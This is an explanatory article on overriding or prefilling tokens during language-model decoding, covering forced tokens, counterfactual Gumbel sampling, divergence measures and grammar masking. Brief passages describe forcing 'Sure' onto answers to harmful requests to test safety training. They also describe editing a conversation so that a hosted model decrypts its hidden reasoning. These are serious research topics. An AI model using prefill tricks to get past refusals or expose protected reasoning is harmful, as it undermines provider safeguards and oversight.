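# Overriding sampled tokens during decoding: uses, distortions and effects on language model outputs

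## How a language model writes, and where a token can be replaced

A language model writes one token, or small piece of text, at a time, using everything written so far as input for the next. An override replaces a token the model has just sampled with a different one before the model continues, so the rest of the answer builds on a token the model did not sample. Researchers use overrides to find out which steps of a model's reasoning matter to its answer, to see how its internal states respond to an error, and to test whether safety training holds once a harmful answer has begun. Developers use milder versions to get answers in a fixed format. In all these uses, the output after an override is partly the result of the intervention, so inferring the model's normal behavior from it requires some care.

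### The generation loop

A language model does not work on words directly. A tokeniser first cuts text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. All the text before a given position, prompt and output together, is the prefix at that position. From the prefix the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. These make up the next-token distribution. Writing then runs as a loop:

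1. The model reads the prefix and computes the next-token distribution.
2. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This is sampling.
3. The engine appends the token to the text.
4. The model reads the new token as part of a longer prefix, and the loop starts again. It ends when the model samples a stop token, which marks the end of the answer, or when the text reaches a length limit.

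A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the token's probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at 0.5. At temperatures close to zero, the engine nearly always picks the most likely token.

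Engines keep a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier positions for reuse at later ones, so the model doesn't have to process the whole prefix again for each new token. According to Baseten, a company that hosts models, the engine first processes the prompt to fill the cache, then runs the model once for each new token. Engineers call the first phase "prefill". Researchers also use the word for an unbroken run of forced tokens, usually at the start of a model's answer or reasoning, which is the sense that matters for overrides.

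Chatbots use the same loop. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, software turns a conversation into a single sequence of tokens, with control tokens to show who is speaking. The model writes the assistant turn. Without the control tokens that open this turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Models learn to write assistant turns during post-training, which follows the initial training on large amounts of text and uses example conversations and rewards for good answers. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before the final answer. Its tokens are sampled like any others, so an experimenter can override them too.

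### Where an override enters

An override takes effect after the engine has sampled a token and before the model reads it. The blog post *Quote* gives a demonstration from February 2026, using an inference engine of the same name. A user's program can intervene at four points: after the engine encodes the prompt, after each pass of the model, after sampling, and after the engine appends a token. Asked for a cat fact, the model introduced one and was about to begin it with "Cats", but the program substituted "Lizards". The model then described a partnership in which geckos climb onto the backs of hunting cats, the cats groom the geckos, and the geckos help remove fleas and ticks.

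The passage is fluent but false. It is one output from one prompt, so it doesn't show how often the same swap would have led the model to correct itself. But the example makes the mechanics easy to see, because the experimenter supplied one word and the model sampled the rest.

Replacing a token changes the text and every later computation that uses the new token, either directly or through the tokens that follow it. The model's weights, which were fixed in training, stay the same. So do the computations at earlier positions, because a model of this kind processes text in one direction, and the computation at each position uses only that position and the ones before it. Replacing the tenth token, for example, can't alter the results for the first nine.

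At the moment of the swap, the model had not yet processed "Cats". Its most recent computation, at the end of its introduction, had produced the distribution from which the engine drew that word. The override removes the word completely, but the computation that favoured it stays in the cache, where later positions can still attend to it. If the engine has already generated a few more tokens, the experimenter has to discard both the text and the cache from the chosen point onward.

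The computation for the earlier text stays exactly as it was only when the engine resumes from its cache. Many experimenters instead send the altered text as a new request, and the model processes all of it again. In theory the results should be the same, but computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on how the hardware groups its calculations. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the difference on three small open models solving school mathematics problems, at positions where the two most likely tokens were close in probability. Two runs that resumed from the cache gave exactly the same probability for the next token at 61 to 94 percent of positions, depending on the set-up. A run on re-fed text matched at only 2.6 to 5.7 percent. In the main experiment, continuations that always took the most likely token diverged within 32 tokens at 22.8 percent of positions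 after re-feeding, compared with 7.9 percent between the two resumed runs.

The errors showed no consistent direction, so averages over many continuations are largely reliable, though a single continuation from re-fed text is less so. Software that keeps the calculations in a fixed order removed the discrepancy.

### On-policy and off-policy text

On-policy text is text that the model sampled, or could plausibly have sampled, from the same prompt. Off-policy text is text in the model's output that the model would not plausibly have produced from the prefix before it. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

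An override is not always off-policy. Matteson forced alternatives only where the log probabilities of the two most likely tokens differed by less than 1, so the second was at least 37 percent as likely as the first. Sampling again could easily have produced the same text. By contrast, the model would be very unlikely to sample "Lizards" at the start of a cat fact. Even a correct, well-written paragraph from another model can be off-policy if this model would have worded it differently. The boundary is not sharp, because a token with a probability of one in a thousand will occasionally appear in a long answer.

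The text after an override is harder to classify. The model sampled every word of the gecko story after "Lizards" from its own distributions, but those distributions depended on a prefix it would hardly ever have produced by itself. The story is evidence of how the model can continue from "Lizards", but very weak evidence of how it answers requests for a cat fact.

### Forms of override

The simplest override replaces one token once. A standing rule replaces a given word every time it comes up. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) uses such a rule to replace each "the" in an answer with an unrelated word. A standing rule is more disruptive than a single swap because it also corrupts any attempted correction that contains the trigger word.

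A prefill forces a run of tokens at once. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the user asks for the Latin word for ant and offers three lettered options. The developer begins the reply with "The answer is (" and limits the model to one token. The model outputs "C". The engine samples nothing at the prefilled positions, so no sampled token is replaced. As after a swap, though, the model's turn contains text it did not generate.

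Experimenters also edit a model's reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) inserted an irrelevant step into a chain of thought, deleted one step or the entire second half, paraphrased one step or the whole chain, or replaced the chain with another model's reasoning on the same problem. They then gave the edited reasoning back to the model as a prefill. Some of these edits are more off-policy than others. An irrelevant step adds text the model didn't write, while a deletion leaves only the model's own words but may create a jump it would never have made.

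The experimenter can also replace the stop token with a word such as "Wait", which makes the model continue past the point where it would have finished.

### Techniques that resemble an override

Forcing a token and editing the prompt both change what the model reads, but a forced token sits in the assistant turn, while an edit to the prompt sits in the user's message or the developer's instructions, which control tokens mark as such. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out that post-training typically trains only the assistant's side of the conversation. A model may therefore treat the same sentence differently depending on whose turn it appears in.

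Reweighting acts earlier in the loop, raising or lowering the probabilities of certain tokens before the engine samples. Masking is the extreme case, in which the probability of forbidden tokens is set to zero. When only one token remains, the result is the same as forcing it.

Steering changes the model's internal states, usually by adding a set of numbers to them. The model may then sample different words, but nobody edits its text. An override edits the text, and changes the internal states only because the model takes the edited text as input.

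Teacher forcing is used in training. The model predicts each next token of an existing text, and the training procedure then gives it the actual next token, whatever it predicted. Suppose the text is "The cat sat" and, after "The cat", the model gives "ran" a probability of 0.4 and "sat" a probability of 0.1. The procedure records a penalty of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, and uses it to adjust the weights so that "sat" becomes more likely. The model makes its next prediction from "The cat sat", even though it gave "ran" a higher probability.

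An override resembles one step of this process because the next input comes from outside the model, but it doesn't score the prediction or change the weights. This similarity may help explain why the model produced the lizard story so easily. Asvin G. and Lindsey note that a model never sees the consequences of its own outputs during its initial training. It spends that whole stage continuing text that other people wrote, so it has practised continuing from words it didn't choose.

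### Words that span several tokens

Experimenters usually think in words, but the engine generates tokens, which may be only parts of words. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, a researcher wanted to wait until a model had written "Chat" and then insert "GPT", so that the model would continue as if it had written "ChatGPT" itself. But "Chat" could also be a complete word or the beginning of "Chatham". A program that looks for whole words often has to wait for the next token before it can identify the word, and then rewind.

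Forced words can also merge with what follows. When Cetoli replaced "the" with "canoe" at the start of an answer about Australia's capital, the model continued the word to make "Canoeberra", then corrected it to "Canberra". A tokeniser can often divide the same string in more than one way, so forced text that looks ordinary on the screen may reach the model as an unusual sequence of tokens. A single character can also span several tokens, according to DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, and a cut between them leaves an unreadable fragment.

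Mismatches of this kind can be mistaken for facts about the model. In another demonstration in *Quote*, a rule changed "angry" to "garnished" while a user asked the model why it could not spell "angry". The model spelled out "A-N-G-R-Y" correctly but kept writing "garnished" for the whole word. This may be because the rule replaced "angry" but did not match the hyphenated spelling. That explanation fits at least as well as the post's suggestion that there are two systems, one that knows the answer and one that cannot stop using the forced word.

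### Who can override a model's tokens

Anyone who can download a model's weights and run them can make any override, and common software covers the main cases. Hugging Face's library lets a developer supply a half-written answer and removes the token that would mark its end, so that the model continues it. With a reasoning model, prefilling the answer closes the reasoning section before generation starts. To force text into the reasoning, the developer fills in the separate reasoning field, which leaves that section open. The weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss models can also be downloaded, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* presents their raw reasoning as material for analysis and safety research.

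Hosted models, which developers can reach only through a company's interface, are much more restricted, and access to some of them has narrowed. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* recommended prefilling, though not in combination with extended reasoning. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to the software vendor Agno's changelog *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Prefilling an answer on the current Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave out temperature and similar settings.

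Anthropic also encrypts Claude's reasoning. If a developer sends that reasoning back after changing the earlier messages, Fable 5.2 rejects the request, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected reasoning dropped. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that this is meant to prevent distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. By editing the conversation before an encrypted passage, a user could otherwise get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning.

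OpenAI likewise hides the reasoning of its hosted models and returns it only in encrypted form. A user's reply in the forum thread, which is not official documentation, says that OpenAI's interface always starts a new assistant message and will not continue a prefilled one. Google's *Thought signatures* describes a narrower check, under which a request to a Gemini 3 model fails if it omits the signature that the model attached to the first tool call in any step of the current turn. That rule does not show whether a developer may prefill an answer.

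DeepSeek is the exception among these companies. Its API has a beta feature that forces the start of an answer, and DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* shows how to use it to make a model reply in Python code. A separate field forces the start of the chain of thought. Neither lets a developer replace a token during generation, but a developer can imitate this by stopping the output, editing it and sending it back as a prefill, which introduces small numerical differences.

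Napa and colleagues could test only open models, including gpt-oss-120B and Kimi K2.5, because the leading proprietary models' interfaces do not accept a prefilled chain of thought. They suspect those proprietary models would be the best at detecting changes to their own reasoning.

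## What forcing a token does to the probabilities of everything else

A model's next-token distributions together determine the probability of every text it could write. Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, define a language model in these terms: the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. For an answer of *n* tokens,

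P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁),

where the vertical bar means "given". The prompt comes before all of these tokens and stays the same, so the formula omits it. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.09.

Suppose an experimenter forces the token *b* at position *k*, whatever the engine sampled there. Because *b* now appears with certainty, its factor in the product of token probabilities becomes 1. A text with *b* at position *k* therefore has its old probability divided by P(*b* | prefix), and a text with any other token there has a probability of zero.

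The engine still samples every other token from the model's own distributions, so the other factors stay the same, but the distribution over whole texts changes. The divisor is the probability the model gave *b* after the prefix, so texts whose prefix made *b* unlikely gain the most.

A rule that acts only when a particular word is sampled distorts the probabilities less. Cetoli's rule replaced every "the" with a substitute word. At each position, the substitute's probability becomes its own plus that of "the", and the other tokens keep their usual probabilities.

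### Forcing a token and selecting runs that contain it

An experimenter can also study *b* without forcing it, by generating many runs and keeping those in which the model sampled *b*. The two methods can give very different results.

Suppose a model begins with either u or w, each with probability 0.5. The token B comes next with probability 0.18 after u and 0.02 after w. The probability of success, such as a correct final answer, is 0.2 after u then B and 0.8 after w then B.

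If the experimenter forces B in every run, half the runs still begin with u and half with w, so the success rate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50. Without intervention, B appears in 9 percent of runs after u and in 1 percent after w, so 90 percent of the runs that contain B began with u. The success rate among runs that contain B is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

| Run | Natural probability | After forcing B | Among runs selected for B |
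|---|---|---|---|
| u, B, success | 0.018 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| u, B, failure | 0.072 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| w, B, success | 0.008 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| w, B, failure | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Any run without B | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |

Selection multiplies the probability of every run with B by 10. Forcing multiplies it by about 5.6 after u and by 50 after w.

Both success rates are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.50 is the average success rate when B is inserted into an answer in progress, while 0.26 is the rate when the model writes B by itself. The second figure doesn't measure the effect of B, because u makes B more likely and also makes success after B less likely. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) draw on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between association, the patterns in what a system does undisturbed,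 and intervention, what it does after someone changes it.

The two methods agree when the prefix is fixed. Among runs that begin with u, the success rate after B is 0.2 whether the experimenter forced B or waited for it. The methods also agree for a prefill at the very start of the answer to a single prompt. They differ across many prompts, because the prompt then varies as u and w did. If a model usually refuses harmful requests, answers that naturally begin with "Sure" will mostly be answers to harmless ones. Forcing "Sure" onto every answer counts harmful requests in proportion to their share of the prompts.

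Forced branches can also be combined to recover the model's natural behavior. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) hold a prefix fixed, force each sufficiently likely token in turn and sample many continuations of each. They then average the results, weighting each branch by the probability the model gave to its forced token. Apart from the omitted rare tokens, this average is the distribution of outcomes the model would have produced from that prefix without forcing.

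### How far forced text lies from natural text

The surprise of a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.61 nats.

Surprise also gives the distance between the forced and natural distributions. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To find it, take texts from the forced distribution Q, compute ln(Q(text)/P(text)) for each, and average. Q and P share every factor except the one at the forced position, so everything else cancels and the ratio is 1/P(*b* | prefix). Its logarithm is the surprise of the forced token. Hence

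divergence = average of −ln P(*b* | prefix),

where the average runs over the prefixes the model writes before the override.

In the example, B has a surprisal of 1.71 nats after u and 3.91 nats after w. Each prefix occurs half the time, so forcing B gives a divergence equal to their average, 2.81 nats. Selection divides the probability of every retained run by 0.10, which gives a divergence of −ln 0.10, or 2.30 nats.

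The selected distribution is closer to the model's natural distribution than any other in which B always appears. Forcing can match it only if B is equally likely after every prefix. Here forcing adds 0.51 nats because it keeps u and w at even odds, whereas nine in ten natural runs containing B began with u. In the other direction, from natural to forced, the divergence is infinite because forcing assigns zero probability to the natural runs without B.

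When several tokens are forced, their surprises add up. Each must be computed from the full prefix, including the tokens already forced, and averaged over any text the model generates in between. Suppose a rare word consists of two tokens, the first with probability 0.01 and the second with probability 0.8 given the first. The total surprise of forcing the word is 4.61 + 0.22 = 4.83 nats, nearly all of it from the first token.

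For a prefill at the start of the answer to one prompt, the divergence requires no averaging and equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model would have written the whole prefill on its own. If the prefill has ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, the divergence is 23 nats, and the model would begin its answer that way about once in ten billion attempts.

### Why two runs cannot isolate the effect of a token

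The simplest experiment is to change one token, let the model finish, and compare the result with the original answer. But the two runs differ in their random draws as well as in that token.

When the output changes after an override, the cause may be fresh sampling rather than the new token. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that names blue as its favorite color because it is the color of the sea. When the experimenter changes "blue" to "purple", the model goes on to thank the user for asking, but it also does so when it restarts from the unchanged word "blue". If an answer succeeds half the time with or without the override, two independent runs will have different outcomes half the time even though the override has no effect.

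One remedy is to sample many rollouts for each branch, where a rollout is a continuation from a fixed prefix to the end of the output. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain of thought is inadequate for causal claims, and they use 100 rollouts per sentence to measure which sentences of a model's reasoning matter. The standard error of a success rate *p* estimated from *n* rollouts is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. At a rate of 0.5 and 100 rollouts, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval extends about 10 points either side of the estimate.

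Comparing two branches is less precise than estimating a rate for one, because both estimates have errors. With 100 rollouts per branch and rates near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the 95 percent interval extends about 14 points either side. A 24-point effect, like the gap between 0.50 and 0.26, would be clear, but a 5-point effect would usually go undetected. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side takes nearly 770 rollouts per branch. Rare outcomes are also hard to measure. If none of 100 rollouts shows a behavior, its true rate could still be about 3 percent.

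More rollouts don't make up for having too few prefixes. A thousand rollouts from u and B would give a precise estimate of 0.2 but wouldn't show that the rate after w and B is 0.8.

### Using the same random noise in both branches

Rollouts measure an average effect. They do not show what would have happened in one particular run if a single token had been different and the random draws had stayed the same. In Pearl's framework, this is a separate kind of question, a counterfactual, and answering it requires an explicit account of how randomness enters the sampling.

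The Gumbel-max construction is a way to sample a token from the model's probabilities. For each token in the vocabulary, the engine draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell. It adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. This is equivalent to giving every token an alarm clock with a random delay, which tends to be shorter for likelier tokens, and picking the token whose clock rings first. With the right distribution of delays, each token is picked exactly as often as its probability requires.

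Once the noise is fixed, the probabilities determine which token is picked, so the experimenter can reuse the same noise after changing the prefix. Suppose tokens A and B have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and noise values of 0.1 and 0.3. Adding each token's noise to the natural log of its probability gives −0.41 for A and −0.62 for B, so the engine picks A, which has the higher total. If an earlier override changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the totals become −0.26 and −0.90, and the engine picks A again. Over many draws, the original and altered branches pick the same token 90 percent of the time with shared noise, but only 54 percent of the time with independent noise.

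*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) introduced this use of the construction and proved that it has a property called counterfactual stability. When the probabilities change but the noise stays the same, the choice can switch to another token only if that token's probability has risen relative to the original token's.

Chatzi and colleagues applied the method to forced tokens in two open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In one demonstration, Llama wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, and they changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. When Llama regenerated the rest with fresh noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same, and the versions diverged only when the captain sighted the island she was looking for. Lyra ended up alone and full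 of regret, while Maeve was reunited with a lost love. Deleting "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the story's last few words.

The method was then tested on answers to 2,000 user questions, with one random token replaced in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half. The replacements were tokens the model was fairly likely to sample. Across the 4,000 altered sequences, continuations with shared noise stayed closer to the original wording than those with fresh noise, for both models and at every sampling setting tested.

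When an experimenter sends part of an answer back as input, generation starts at a later position, so reusing the same random seed no longer lines up the random numbers with the tokens they originally helped to choose. Chatzi and colleagues solve this by saving the state of the random number generator at every step. However, the random numbers are still tied to token positions. If one branch gains an extra word, the later random numbers fall on different parts of the sentence and the link between the branches weakens.

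Ravfogel and colleagues extended the idea to texts for which nobody had saved the noise. Their procedure draws random noise values that would produce the observed token at every position, then replays them in an altered model with the same prompt. In one test, they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome. On 500 unrelated openings from Wikipedia, this edit and a similar one about koalas changed roughly 10 to 15 percent of the text. On 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris, 54.6 percent of the replayed versions named Rome and the rest still named Paris. Other details also changed. In one case, a museum founded in Paris in 1308 became one founded in Rome in 1108 by a pope. Replaying the noise revealed these side effects in individual sentences, which comparing unrelated samples would not have done. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to adjust how closely a new text resembles a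 reference text.

Shared noise can also reduce the number of rollouts needed to estimate an average effect. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) derives the reduction for comparisons between two models, and the same algebra applies to two branches of one model. Sharing noise lowers the variance of the difference between the two scores by twice their covariance, which measures how strongly they rise and fall together. Suppose the success rates are 0.5 and 0.4 and the covariance is 0.15. The variance drops from 0.49 to 0.19, so about 60 percent fewer rollouts give the same precision.

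In experiments, similar models needed up to 75 percent fewer samples, while very different models showed essentially no benefit. An early override that changes the direction of the text would probably also gain little.

### Why the noise model is an assumption

Sampling mechanisms that produce identical next-token probabilities can still imply different outcomes for a particular run had another token been chosen. Beckers (2025) gives a simple proof in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*. For example, suppose answers succeed 30 percent of the time with token *b* and 50 percent of the time with token *a*, and one run with *b* succeeds. Whether that run would also have succeeded with *a* depends on the sampling mechanism.

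In one possible mechanism, 30 percent of noise values lead to success only with *b*, 50 percent only with *a*, and 20 percent with neither, so the run that succeeded with *b* would certainly have failed with *a*. In another, 30 percent lead to success with both tokens, 20 percent only with *a*, and 50 percent with neither, so the same run would certainly have succeeded with *a*. Both mechanisms produce the observed success rates, so they can't be distinguished by running more rollouts.

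Inverse transform sampling, a common alternative to Gumbel-max, lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and picks the one at a random point. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the point is 0.42, which falls on B. If the probabilities become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the same point falls on A, even though B's probability grew by the largest factor. Gumbel-max would have kept B. Ordering the tokens differently could also have changed which one was picked. When Chatzi and colleagues tried this sampler, sharing noise still kept texts closer to the originals than fresh noise did, but less so than with Gumbel-max.

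One argument for Gumbel-max is that it is counterfactually stable, although other mechanisms are too, and they give different answers. Another is that it is already used in practice: Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, implements it. Ravfogel and colleagues show that Gumbel-max is the only option if each token's score is a fixed value plus independent noise from a common distribution, but they accept that this form is an assumption.

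Stability may also be the wrong goal, because the same token can mean different things in different contexts. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which option 2 means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another. If a player hid from the bear, reusing the same sampling noise makes option 2 more likely in the lion scene, even though the cautious choice now has a different number.

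Beckers would drop the noise model and run the model again on the altered text, treating each result as something that might have happened. This seems the better default for most experiments with overrides, because the average effect of a forced token is the same under every noise model that reproduces the model's probabilities. Claims about individual runs are less secure. If an override lowers the success rate from 0.5 to 0.4, the share of all runs it turned from success to failure could be anything from 10 to 50 percent, depending on the sampling mechanism, so an experimenter who reports that share should name the sampler.

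### Probabilities after prefixes the model almost never reaches

After a forced token, the model still samples later tokens from its own conditional probabilities, however unusual the prefix is. In the example, w followed by B occurs in 1 percent of natural runs and in half of the forced ones. The model does succeed at a rate of 0.8 after that prefix, but this has little effect on its behavior without forcing because the prefix is so rare in natural runs.

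Longer prefills can move the context much further from text the model would have sampled itself. The formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so a model has a next-token distribution after any string, including strings unlike anything in its training. Many engines, however, exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. Under those settings, a forced token outside the permitted set has a natural probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite and there are no natural runs to select for comparison.

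The probability of a prefix also limits how much it can contribute to ordinary behavior. If a model would begin only one in ten billion answers with a certain prefix, that prefix leads to at most one harmful answer per ten billion answers, even if the model always gives a harmful answer after it. The model might reach the same harmful answer through other openings, and measuring how often requires runs without the prefill.

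## Token rules in everyday use, and which of them preserve the model's distribution

Commercial systems apply a rule at every token more often than they force a single token, which is rare. These rules are used to guarantee that another program can read the output, generate text faster, mark it as machine-written or keep it safe. Many of them change the model's distribution over whole texts. Speculative decoding and some watermarks leave it unchanged, and two methods from 2026 put a limit on the change.

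### Masking and its bias

A program that expects JSON, a standard format for structured data, may fail if the model leaves out a bracket. Masking prevents this. At each step, a parser works out which tokens could still lead to output that fits the format's formal rules, called its grammar. The engine rules out all other tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Every completed output is then valid.

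Rescaling also makes some valid outputs much more common than they should be. Suppose a model begins with "a" 60 percent of the time and "b" 40 percent, and its ending is valid 10 percent of the time after "a" and 90 percent after "b". Without a mask, 6 percent of all runs begin with "a" and end validly, and 36 percent begin with "b" and end validly, so "a" begins 14 percent of the valid outputs (6 of 42). A mask that blocks only invalid endings raises that share to 60 percent, because it leaves the probabilities of "a" and "b" unchanged.

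Masking keeps the probability of starting with `a` at 60 percent, because both first tokens can lead to a valid ending and the mask allows both. It then removes the invalid endings, so every run that began with `a` finishes validly, although nine in ten would have failed without the mask.

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed the effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produces about 90 percent of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1. The mask allowed either digit at the start, but after a 0 it allowed only more zeros. Only 30 percent of the masked outputs ended in 1. Anyone who judged the model by these outputs would wrongly conclude that it can't follow the instruction.

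### Sampling from the model's own valid outputs

A better target is the model's distribution given that the output is valid. Invalid outputs get zero probability, and valid ones keep their relative probabilities. Rejection sampling samples from this distribution exactly, because the engine generates complete outputs without a mask and discards the invalid ones. In the example, this takes 1/0.42, or about 2.4, attempts per valid output on average.

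Resampling the whole output until it follows the rule becomes impractical as outputs get longer. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that if each token has a probability *p* of breaking the rule, an output of *d* tokens needs 1/(1 − *p*)ᵈ attempts on average. At an error rate of 1 percent and a length of 500 tokens, that is about 150 attempts.

To reach the target one token at a time, the engine would need to know how likely the model is to finish validly after each candidate token if nobody intervened. Call this probability *c*. The correct rule is then

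Q(token | prefix) ∝ P(token | prefix) × *c*(prefix + token),

where Q is the target distribution, P is the model's own, and ∝ means "proportional to". In the example, the weights are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for a and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for b, which gives the correct 14 percent. Masking amounts to setting *c* to 1 wherever any valid ending exists, however unlikely. An exact value of *c* requires the total probability of all valid continuations, and there are far too many to add up.

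Park and colleagues introduced an algorithm, ASAp, that estimates *c* from its own samples:

1. Set *c* to 1 for every prefix that can still lead to a valid output, and to 0 for every other prefix. This is ordinary masking.
2. Sample a complete output, weighting each candidate token by its probability times the current estimate of *c*.
3. Go back through that output from the end to the beginning. At each prefix, replace *c* with a sum over all possible next tokens, in which each token contributes its probability times its own *c*.
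4. Sample again with the new estimates, and repeat.

Suppose the endings in the example are single tokens and the first sample begins with a. Step 3 then lowers *c* after a from 1 to 0.1. In the second sample, a has a weight of 0.06 and b still has 0.40, so the probability of a is 13 percent. Once a sample has begun with b, *c* after b drops to 0.9, and the probability of a settles at 14 percent. The estimates never fall below the true values, and they converge to them with enough samples.

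ASAp can need a very large number of samples to approach the model's distribution. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 tasks with Mistral-7B, and on some tasks the distribution had barely improved by the end. Getting closer to the model's distribution also gives better answers only if that distribution favors good answers. On a task that involved combining names, ASAp wrote a correct program 1,588 times and masking only 12 times. On another, which involved extracting initials, ASAp succeeded 69 times and masking 363 times, because masking happened to favor the most likely output.

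### Cheaper corrections

Later methods are faster but approximate. Melcer and colleagues describe masking and ASAp as two versions of one procedure that differ in how far they go back after an error. Masking deletes only the offending token, while their version of ASAp restarts the whole output. Approximately aligned decoding goes back to a randomly chosen point, most often a recent token where the model was uncertain.

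In one test, Mistral-7B answered 25 prompts with lipograms, texts that avoid a particular letter, in this case a vowel. Human raters scored the quality of the writing. In another test, Starcoder2-15B wrote programs while a checker ruled out references to functions that do not exist. The program scores below cover the 233 tasks on which the methods gave different outputs.

| Method | Lipogram quality, 1 to 5 | Model runs per token, lipograms | Programs that passed their tests | Model runs per token, programs |
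|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.68 | 1.00 | 21.4% | 1.00 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 1.00 | 22.1% | 1.01 |
| Approximately aligned decoding | 4.52 | 4.20 | 25.9% | 1.08 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 321 | 26.1% | 1.56 |

Masking produced misspellings such as "investiging computionl modeles" and Cyrillic letters that look like the banned ones. ASAp scored badly on lipograms because it usually reached the limit of 2,000 model runs after a few words. On programs, where errors were rarer, it did as well as the approximate method but needed somewhat more computation.

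Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, start from a complete sentence the model wrote without constraints. For each position, they compute how likely every alternative token would be if the rest of the sentence stayed the same. They then treat the positions as independent so that they can feasibly sample a nearby sentence that satisfies the constraint exactly. Finally, they weight several such sentences to correct for this approximation and pick one according to the weights. The result always satisfies the constraint, but its distribution approaches the target only as the number of sentences grows. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the published algorithm scores every version of the sentence that differs by one token.

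With a small network trained to find the lowest-weight path across a game map, the method raised the share of correct answers from 62 to 78 percent, and every path was valid. It also solved every Sudoku puzzle in a test with Llama 3 8B, compared with 31 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 41 percent for GPT-4o mini without constraints. Nearly any method that guarantees validity would score close to 100 percent on this Sudoku test, because the constraint contained the rules of the game and a puzzle with only ten empty cells usually has a single valid solution. A more informative test used a list of banned words. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, masking the words lowered the rate of toxic output from 38 to 32 percent, and resampling lowered it to 28 percent with no further loss of fluency.

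The newest of these methods learns the correction in advance. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) generate 1,000 outputs per grammar without a mask and record whether each is valid. They then train a small classifier to predict validity from the candidate token and the state of the parser, which the masking software computes anyway. During generation, the engine multiplies each allowed token's probability by the classifier's prediction, an estimate of *c*.

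They tested it with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for short logical formulas and measured each method's divergence from the target. For scale, masking in the example with a and b has a divergence of 0.45 nats. The simpler of two classifiers that used the full parser state came closer to the target than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars, in one case reducing the divergence from 0.38 to 0.03 nats. It took 2.5 seconds per output, versus 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. It was faster than masking because it avoided openings that force a long ending. ASAp had only 100 samples per grammar, so the comparison shows its performance long before convergence. On four database queries with larger vocabularies, the same classifier beat masking on three and did worse on the fourth.

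### Whether a required format makes answers worse

Developers usually care more about whether the answers are right than about the distribution of outputs, and researchers disagree about how much a required format affects accuracy. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) compared JSON output with free text and found that strict formats may hurt reasoning but can help with classification, where they narrow the choice of answers.

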